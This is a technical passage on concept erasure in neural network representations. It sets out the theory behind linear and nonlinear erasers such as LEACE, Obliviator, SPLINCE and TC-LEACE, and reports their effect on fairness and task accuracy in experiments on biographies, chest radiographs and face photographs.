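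A chain of linear classifiers can also supply the nonlinear step by itself. The first classifier's scores are linear in the erased vectors, so a linear reader cannot recover $Z$ from them. But a classifier with several labels then picks the highest score, which is a nonlinear operation. Ravfogel and colleagues pointed this out after earlier papers, including *Null It Out*, had implied that a linear layer placed after a linear eraser could not bring the concept back.

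A classifier for the four corners can have four labels with weight vectors $\alpha(1,1)$, $\alpha(-1,1)$, $\alpha(-1,-1)$ and $\alpha(1,-1)$, where $\alpha>0$. Each point then scores highest for the label of its own quadrant, and with $\alpha=5$ the softmax gives that label a probability above 99.99%. A second linear model that receives only the predicted label can recover $Z$ without error by giving a weight of $+1$ to the first and third quadrants and $-1$ to the other two. Ravfogel and colleagues prove the same for any data that lines or hyperplanes divide into regions whose points all belong to the same class of $Z$.

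For classifiers with only two labels, they prove that the predictions reveal no more about $Z$ than the guarded vectors do. But the proof covers only models that output one of two fixed probabilities, $\delta$ on one side of a threshold and $1-\delta$ on the other (here $\delta$ is a number, not the mean difference). The V-information of such models is the accuracy gain times a constant, so the result in effect assumes that the vectors are guarded in terms of accuracy.

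A linear threshold can still be informative about $Z$ when the class means are equal. On the four corners, the rule $x_1+x_2>1$ selects a quarter of the data, all of it in class 1. One third of the remaining points belong to class 1. Knowing whether the rule selects a point lowers the best cross-entropy for $Z$ from 0.693 to 0.477, although no ordinary log-linear model can get below 0.693 using the vectors themselves.

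Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to hide gender in BERT's vectors for short biographies. They then trained two linear models together, the first to assign each biography one of 2 to 64 arbitrary labels and the second to predict gender from the label. With four to eight labels, the pair recovered gender almost perfectly. These labels had nothing to do with professions, and the researchers note that ordinary classifiers need not leak as much. For 15 pairs of professions, classifiers trained to tell the two professions apart revealed far less about gender than classifiers built to leak it.

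The pair of models amounts to a neural network with one small hidden layer. Most models contain many such layers, so erasing a concept in the middle of a language model does not stop later layers from using it. Suppose the next layer has two ReLU units, which compute $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)$ and $\max(0,\,-x_1-x_2)$. On the four corners, class 1 gives the pairs $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and class 0 gives $(0,0)$ both times. The class means were equal before the layer but are now $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. Concept scrubbing erases before every layer, which removes such differences as they arise, but each layer still receives vectors from which a nonlinear function could compute the concept.

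### Equal means of nonlinear features

The theorem also covers nonlinear predictors whose features are fixed in advance, such as the polynomial predictors of Quirke and Belrose. For a list $\phi(x)$ of functions of $x$ with finite averages, $\mathbb{E}[\phi(X) \mid Z=i]$ is the same for every class if and only if no predictor of the form $b + W\phi(x)$ beats the best constant under any convex loss. On the four corners, adding the product $x_1x_2$ as a third feature makes the concept predictable, because the product averages $+1$ in class 1 and $-1$ in class 0.

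Applying LEACE to $\phi(X)$ guards $Z$ against linear predictors but not against nonlinear ones. In this example the three features are uncorrelated, so LEACE deletes the third and leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unchanged, and anyone can compute the product again from those two. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, make this criticism of earlier erasers that work in a nonlinear feature space, such as the kernel versions of SAL and R-LACE. Those erasers stop predictors that are linear in the chosen features, but a predictor that applies a further nonlinear function to the output can still predict the concept. The features must therefore have equal class means when they are recomputed from the *erased* vectors.

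Kernel methods work with very long or infinite lists of features $\phi(x)$ without writing them out. They use only the inner products $k(x,x') = \langle\phi(x),\phi(x')\rangle$, where the function $k$ is called a kernel. A kernel is *characteristic* if two different distributions never have the same average of $\phi$. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}$ is characteristic. With such a kernel, equal class means of $\phi(X)$ make the class distributions identical, so $X$ and $Z$ are independent and no reader of any kind can predict the concept.

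For two classes, the squared distance between the means of $\phi$ needs only averages of the kernel over pairs of points, within and between classes. On the four corners, two independent draws from the same class are equally likely to coincide or to lie at a squared distance of 8. Draws from different classes always lie at a squared distance of 4. With the Gaussian kernel this gives

$$\lVert \mathbb{E}[\phi(X)\mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(X)\mid Z=0]\rVert^2 = 1 + e^{-8\gamma} - 2e^{-4\gamma} = (1-e^{-4\gamma})^2,$$

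which is positive for every $\gamma > 0$, although the ordinary means coincide.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses the same idea to measure dependence more generally. It is the sum of the squared singular values of the cross-covariance between features of $X$ and features of $Z$. With linear features of $X$ and one-hot labels, HSIC is the sum of the squared entries of $\Sigma_{XZ}$, which is zero when the class means are equal. With characteristic kernels, HSIC is zero only when $X$ and $Z$ are independent.

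### What nonlinear erasers achieve and cost

No closed formula is known for the map that makes HSIC zero while changing the vectors as little as possible, so nonlinear erasers are trained numerically. Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, alternates between two steps. It first trains a small neural network whose output has a low HSIC with the protected attribute and a high HSIC with the original vectors and any available task labels. It then keeps the nonlinear features of the output that have zero covariance with the attribute and carry the most information about the original vectors and those labels.

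The failure of a single nonlinear probe is weak evidence of erasure. Akbari and colleagues measure what remains by the best of ten nonlinear probes: three runs of a neural network and seven support vector machines with Gaussian kernels. When they tried to erase gender with a single deep network instead of repeated steps, the neural probes fell to chance, but one of the support vector machines still reached about 80%.

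Obliviator brought the probes close to chance on all the datasets, while the best earlier method left them 12 to 14 points above chance on BERT vectors tuned to the task. How much erasure hurts the task depends heavily on how the attribute relates to it. In one experiment, the task was to predict whether a tweet is happy or sad, and the attribute was the writer's race, inferred from dialect. Akbari and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English, gave the sad tweets the opposite proportion, and erased race without using the sentiment labels.

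| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | Sentiment accuracy with race at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Some of this loss is unavoidable. If happy and sad tweets are equally common and the share is 80%, a decision that is independent of race can match the true sentiment at most 70% of the time, however good the vectors are.

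Erasure also takes time, most of it near the end. When erasing gender from BERT vectors of biographies, Obliviator needed 22 seconds to lower the probes' accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance. On BERT vectors already tuned to predict professions, erasure took more than an hour in total.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, keep more of the useful information with a simpler objective. They train an encoder to turn $x$ into an erased vector, and a decoder to reconstruct $x$ from that vector and the concept's true label. A penalty on HSIC pushes the erased vector towards independence from the concept. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the erased vector can drop the concept without harming the reconstruction, but it must keep everything else.

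On BERT's biographies, where always guessing the more common gender is right 53.7% of the time, they report these results.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy, nonlinear probe | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | above 99% | 80.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder and decoder, without profession labels | about 56% | about 74% |

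Hiding gender from nonlinear readers thus lowered profession accuracy by about six points. LEACE, which hides gender only from linear readers, lowered it by about one point on the biographies with BERT after Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier. For vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter language model, the encoder reduced profession accuracy from 84.8% to 76.3%, with gender accuracy at about 57%.

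Simai and colleagues also prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the erased vector is exactly independent of the concept, no other vector computed from $x$ and independent of the concept contains more information about $x$. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the vectors, but gender and profession are hardly independent. Training may also meet neither condition exactly, whereas LEACE satisfies its condition on the fitting data by construction.

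They tested how far the erased vectors were from being independent of race, using new examples from two sets of tweets. A permutation test compares the measured HSIC with its values after shuffling the labels. At the level they chose, it should reject independence by chance in about one of 20 samples. For the original BERT vectors, it rejected independence in all 20 samples of 1,000 tweets. For the erased vectors, it did so in none of the samples of 1,000, but in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000 on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other. Some dependence on race therefore remains after erasure, though it takes thousands of examples to detect.

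## Equal means on a sample, on new data and within subgroups

The theorem applies to a single distribution. An eraser makes the class means equal on the finite sample used to fit it. But people apply erasers to new examples, where the class means are only approximately equal. They also often care about a subgroup, such as the nurses in a set of biographies, and the class means within that subgroup may differ widely.

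### What remains on new data

He and colleagues estimate the remaining difference in whitened coordinates, in which the vectors of each class have a variance of about 1 in every direction. Let $\delta$ be the true mean difference and $\hat\delta = \delta + \xi$ the estimate from $n$ examples, a share $p$ of them in class 1. The two class means come from $np$ and $n(1-p)$ examples, so each coordinate of the error $\xi$ has the variance

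$$\frac{1}{np} + \frac{1}{n(1-p)} = \frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

The eraser deletes the direction of $\hat\delta$, which is slightly rotated from that of $\delta$. The component of $\delta$ perpendicular to $\hat\delta$ survives. If $\delta$ is long compared with $\xi$, the squared length of this component is about

$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)},$$

so for fixed class proportions it scales as $d/n$. The length of $\delta$ cancels out. A longer $\delta$ makes the angle of the rotation smaller, but the same angle leaves more of a longer vector behind.

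The formula gives the following values for a strongly encoded concept in vectors of 768 dimensions, the same length as BERT's. The last column assumes normally distributed classes and an attacker who knows the direction of the remaining difference.

| Fitting sample | Squared difference on new data | Difference in standard deviations | AUROC of a probe on the fitting data | AUROC of the attacker on new data |
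|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, split 50/50 | 3.07 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 10,000, split 50/50 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 10,000, split 90/10 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 100,000, split 50/50 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Real attackers must estimate the direction from labeled examples, so He and colleagues treat this AUROC only as a rough upper reference. In their experiments on face photographs, linear attackers reached 0.538 to 0.554 on new images after LEACE. The fitting samples contained roughly 93,000 images, and for that size the formula gives 0.55 if half the faces have the attribute and 0.58 if a tenth do.

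A probe trained on the erased fitting data performs at chance whatever the sample size, so chance performance there confirms only that the eraser's arithmetic is correct.

A meaningful test of erasure needs examples that were not used to fit the eraser. Training a classifier on half of the fitting data and testing it on the other half does not work. Suppose the two halves have the same class counts. The class means are equal overall after erasure, so the mean differences in the two halves are exact opposites. If a logistic regression beats the best constant predictor on one half, its weights have a positive inner product with that half's mean difference. Their inner product with the other half's mean difference is then negative, so the classifier cannot beat the best constant there, even if it would on new examples.

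A larger sample reduces sampling error, but it does not help if the new data come from a different population. For example, a change in the proportions of subgroups within a class can move the class mean. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues name this sensitivity to population changes as a limitation of INLP, and it applies equally to erasers that use a formula.

### A conflict between overall means and means within a task class

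Suppose the erased vectors should hide $Z$ but still predict another label $W$, the task. For example, take biographies of surgeons and nurses in which 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons. Gender is $Z$, with men as class 1, and $W=1$ means that the person is a surgeon. Let $\pi_z$ be the share of surgeons in group $z$. For any linear score, let $m_z$ be the average among the group's nurses, and let $d_z$ be the amount by which its surgeons score higher on average. The average over the whole group is then $m_z + \pi_z d_z$. If the vectors linearly guard gender, this average is the same for men and women, so

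$$m_1 - m_0 = \pi_0 d_0 - \pi_1 d_1.$$

If surgeons score 1 higher than nurses in both groups, the right-hand side is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$.

| | Nurses | Surgeons | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (20% surgeons) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Men (80% surgeons) | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Within each profession, men score 0.6 lower than women. Someone who knows a person's profession can therefore use the score to guess their gender.

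Unequal gaps can remove the difference in one profession but not in both. With a gap of 1.6 for women and 0.4 for men, female and male nurses can both average 0, but male surgeons then score 1.2 lower than female surgeons. Removing the difference in both professions requires the same gap $d$ for both groups, and equal group averages then require $0.2d = 0.8d$, so $d=0$. He and colleagues prove more generally that if $W$ and $Z$ are associated and the vectors linearly guard $Z$ overall, every linear score that separates the task classes on average has unequal means across the groups of $Z$ within at least one class.

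The same score no longer has equal means on data with different proportions. If half of the men and half of the women in a new set are surgeons, the group means are $-0.1$ and $0.5$, and a larger fitting sample would not remove this difference of 0.6.

The shift also makes the score worse at its task. Suppose the scores in each of the four cells are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. A surgeon then scores higher than a nurse of the same gender with probability 0.92. For a male surgeon and a female nurse, the probability is only 0.71, because their averages are 0.4 apart. For a female surgeon and a male nurse, it is 0.99. If men and women are equally common, 64% of all surgeon–nurse pairs consist of a male surgeon and a female nurse, so the AUROC for the task is 0.79, compared with 0.92 without the shift.

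An identity for the covariance extends the argument from scores to vectors. Let $q$ be the probability that $W=1$. Within task class $w$, let $c_w$ be the covariance between $X$ and $Z$, $\rho_w$ the share with $Z=1$, and $\nu_w$ the mean of $X$. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\nu_1-\nu_0).$$

Linear guardedness makes the left-hand side zero. If $\nu_0$ and $\nu_1$, the task means, still differ and $\rho_0 \ne \rho_1$, then at least one of $c_0$ and $c_1$ is nonzero.

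The identity also applies when the vectors contain no linear information about $Z$ within either task class before erasure, so that $c_0 = c_1 = 0$. Their covariance with $Z$ is then a multiple of $\nu_1 - \nu_0$. Every affine map that guards $Z$ deletes that direction, which removes everything a linear predictor could use for the task.

Class means can differ within task classes even if $W$ and $Z$ are independent. In the four-corners dataset, where the class is the sign of $x_1x_2$, suppose the task is to predict the sign of $x_1$. The overall class means are equal, and each task class contains the same share of both classes. Yet $x_2$ separates the classes perfectly among the points with $x_1=1$, and also among those with $x_1=-1$.

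The conflict also arises with nonlinear erasers. He et al. prove that if $W$ and $Z$ are associated, vectors that are fully independent of $Z$ but contain some information about $W$ must depend on $Z$ within at least one task class.

### Preserving the covariance with the task

SPLINCE is the later name of SPLICE, the eraser introduced in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. It imposes two conditions on the matrix $P$:

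$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\Sigma_{XW} = \Sigma_{XW}.$$

The first condition is the usual one for guardedness, and the second keeps the covariance with the task unchanged. Among the matrices that satisfy both, SPLINCE selects the one that changes the data least.

For a binary concept and task, with centred data, this map has the form

$$r(x) = x - \frac{a^{\top}x}{a^{\top}\delta}\,\delta.$$

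LEACE has the same form with $a = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta$. SPLINCE instead requires $a$ to be perpendicular to the mean difference between the task classes, so the amount it subtracts has the same average in both classes. This is impossible if the two mean differences are parallel, as they are when $c_0=c_1=0$.

SPLINCE is subject to the same conflict. It satisfies $\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z)=0$ and, by design, keeps $\nu_1-\nu_0$ at its original size, so by the identity above, $X$ must have nonzero covariance with $Z$ inside at least one task class. A linear classifier retrained without a penalty also makes the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE, since both delete only $\delta$. In a chest radiograph experiment by He and colleagues, results for retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between the two erasers.

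The second condition does help when the classifier has fixed or penalised weights. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* measured the task covariance left in BERT's vectors when 90% of the men in the training data are professors and 90% of the women are not. LEACE left 7% of the covariance's squared length, and SAL left 0.1%. With a penalty on the weights, classifiers trained after SPLINCE were more accurate on balanced test data, but this advantage disappeared as the penalty approached zero.

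The same paper tested language models with frozen weights on prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". It erased a score for how stereotypically male each profession is and tried to preserve a score for factual gender, which distinguishes "waiter" from "waitress". In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59. This factor fell to 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE. For the factual score, the factor fell from 15.7 to 12.1 after LEACE but rose to 24.3 after SPLINCE, so SPLINCE strengthened the model's use of factual gender.

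### Equalising means within each task class

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which changes the target to $Pc_0 = 0$ and $Pc_1 = 0$, so that the two groups have equal means within each task class. It is ordinary LEACE applied to a concept with two coordinates, one per task class. Each coordinate equals $Z-\rho_w$ for examples in its own task class and zero for all others. This gives one affine map that deletes at most two directions. The map can be applied without either label, although fitting it requires both for every example.

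In exchange, TC-LEACE gives up overall guardedness. With $c_0$ and $c_1$ at zero, the identity leaves

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X',Z) = (\rho_1-\rho_0)\operatorname{Cov}(X',W)$$

for the erased vectors $X'$. In the example, male and female nurses can both average 0 and male and female surgeons 1, but the group averages are then 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women. A linear predictor can use that difference to guess gender.

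Whether this is acceptable depends on the purpose. If the recipient of the vectors is allowed to know the profession, they can already make the same guess from it. An employer who wants equal average scores for men and women needs the overall condition and has to accept the differences within professions.

### Chest tubes and faces

He and colleagues tested a case in which hospitals share vectors instead of X-rays, using 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide is the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. If the task gap is the same in both groups, overall guardedness would therefore force images with a tube to score lower than images without one that have the same diagnosis, by about three quarters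 of the task gap.

The table gives AUROCs on new patients for vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs. "Best attacker" means whichever of a logistic regression and a neural network did better on validation data.

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
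| Detecting a tube within a diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detecting a tube within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a tube without knowing the diagnosis, best attacker | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

LEACE reduced the linear classifier's performance by 0.176, and 73% of this loss came from pairs of images in which only one has a tube. The classifier became much worse at detecting treated pneumothoraces than untreated ones, as expected from the forced shift. TC-LEACE avoided three quarters of the loss and left about the same leakage within each diagnosis. The last row includes what the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube, so an auditor who looked only at that row would wrongly conclude that TC-LEACE hides the tube less well.

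After LEACE, the attacker still predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, so the vectors contain information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. A common audit would miss this because it compares the attacker with someone who knows only the task label. Across all patients, the attacker's AUROC is 0.804, lower than the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone.

Much of the linear attacker's success comes from sampling error rather than the conflict. When He and colleagues also fitted the erasers to the test images, the attacker's AUROC after LEACE was 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. On new patients, TC-LEACE did worst among those without pneumothorax, where only about 100 of the fitting images showed a tube. With so few, the formula for the sampling error gives the error a squared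 length of about 8, so the eraser can hardly locate the direction it should delete.

Another method subtracts from each vector the average of its own group, as Oracle LEACE does. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network then detected the tube better than in the original vectors, with an AUROC of 0.944 instead of 0.877. Part of the difference between the two groups' averages comes from the diagnosis. The subtraction removes that part too, which pushes the groups apart within each diagnosis.

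To test a wider range of associations, He and colleagues used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled with attributes such as smiling and wearing earrings. They tested 85 pairs of a task and an attribute with four image models. After LEACE, the best attacker detected the attribute among images with the same task label with an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the model. It kept between 91.5% and 97.3% of its original advantage over chance. Most of the remaining advantage was nonlinear, so the theorem would not cover it even without subgroups. For CLIP, one of the four models, a linear attacker given the task label reached an average AUROC of 0.579, and 0.619 on the third of pairs with the strongest association.

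Linear classifiers also lost more when the association was stronger. Their loss from pairs of images that differ in the attribute averaged 0.011 to 0.014 over all 85 tasks, but 0.031 to 0.039 in the most strongly associated third. The calculation with normally distributed scores, applied to the original vectors, predicted this loss with an average error of about 0.003, so one can estimate the loss before erasing anything. TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss in the strongly associated third and slightly increased it in the weakest third, where it deletes an extra direction for little benefit. Over all pairs, the improvement did not reach the significance threshold set in advance.

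### The true-positive gap in biographies

Experiments on biographies also measure fairness within task classes. They use the true-positive gap, which is the difference between how often a classifier recognises men's and women's professions. Both this measure and the dataset come from *Bias in Bios* (2019). Such gaps can compound an existing imbalance. Suppose 20% of surgeons are women, and a recruiter's classifier recognises 50% of the women and 70% of the men. Women then make up only about 15% of the surgeons it finds. *Bias in Bios* found that the gap still followed the gender balance of the profession after explicit gender words, such as pronouns, were removed.

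In the biography experiment in *LEACE*, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 with the original profession classifier, but only to 0.158 with a refitted one. With the original classifier, the gap's correlation with the share of women in each profession also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. Equal class means on the fitting data give men and women the same average score under either classifier, so they cannot explain why the gap is nearly twice as large with the refitted one.

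A more likely explanation is that overall guardedness leaves differences between men and women within a profession largely unconstrained. A refitted classifier can use these differences wherever they help to predict professions, and nothing in its training discourages this. The forced shift is probably not the main reason, because the dataset has 28 professions and a typical one accounts for less than 4% of the biographies. The share of all men who are in that profession and the share of all women who are in it can therefore differ by only a few percentage points.

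Later experiments also found modest reductions after refitting, with one exception. Models and training procedures differ between rows, so results are comparable only within a row.

| Vectors | Original gap | LEACE, original classifier | LEACE, classifier trained on erased vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, *LEACE* | 0.198 | 0.084 | 0.158 |
| BERT trained on professions, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* | 0.142 | 0.121 | 0.131 |
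| BERT, Singh and colleagues | 0.155 | not reported | 0.137 |
| GPT-2, Singh and colleagues | 0.168 | not reported | 0.093 |
| Llama 2, Singh and colleagues | 0.143 | not reported | 0.133 |

SPLINCE gave almost the same gaps as LEACE in the second experiment, 0.124 with the original classifier and 0.133 after refitting. Singh and colleagues got a larger reduction on BERT, to 0.093, by matching the covariance matrices of men and women as well as their means, but accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

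Ravfogel and colleagues had already noted in *Null It Out* that gender can be guarded in a dataset as a whole while a classifier still recovers it among the nurses. In each round of INLP on the biographies, they therefore trained the gender classifier on people in one randomly chosen profession. After 300 such classifiers, the gap on BERT's vectors had fallen from 0.184 to 0.095, but profession accuracy had also fallen, from 80.9% to 75.2%.
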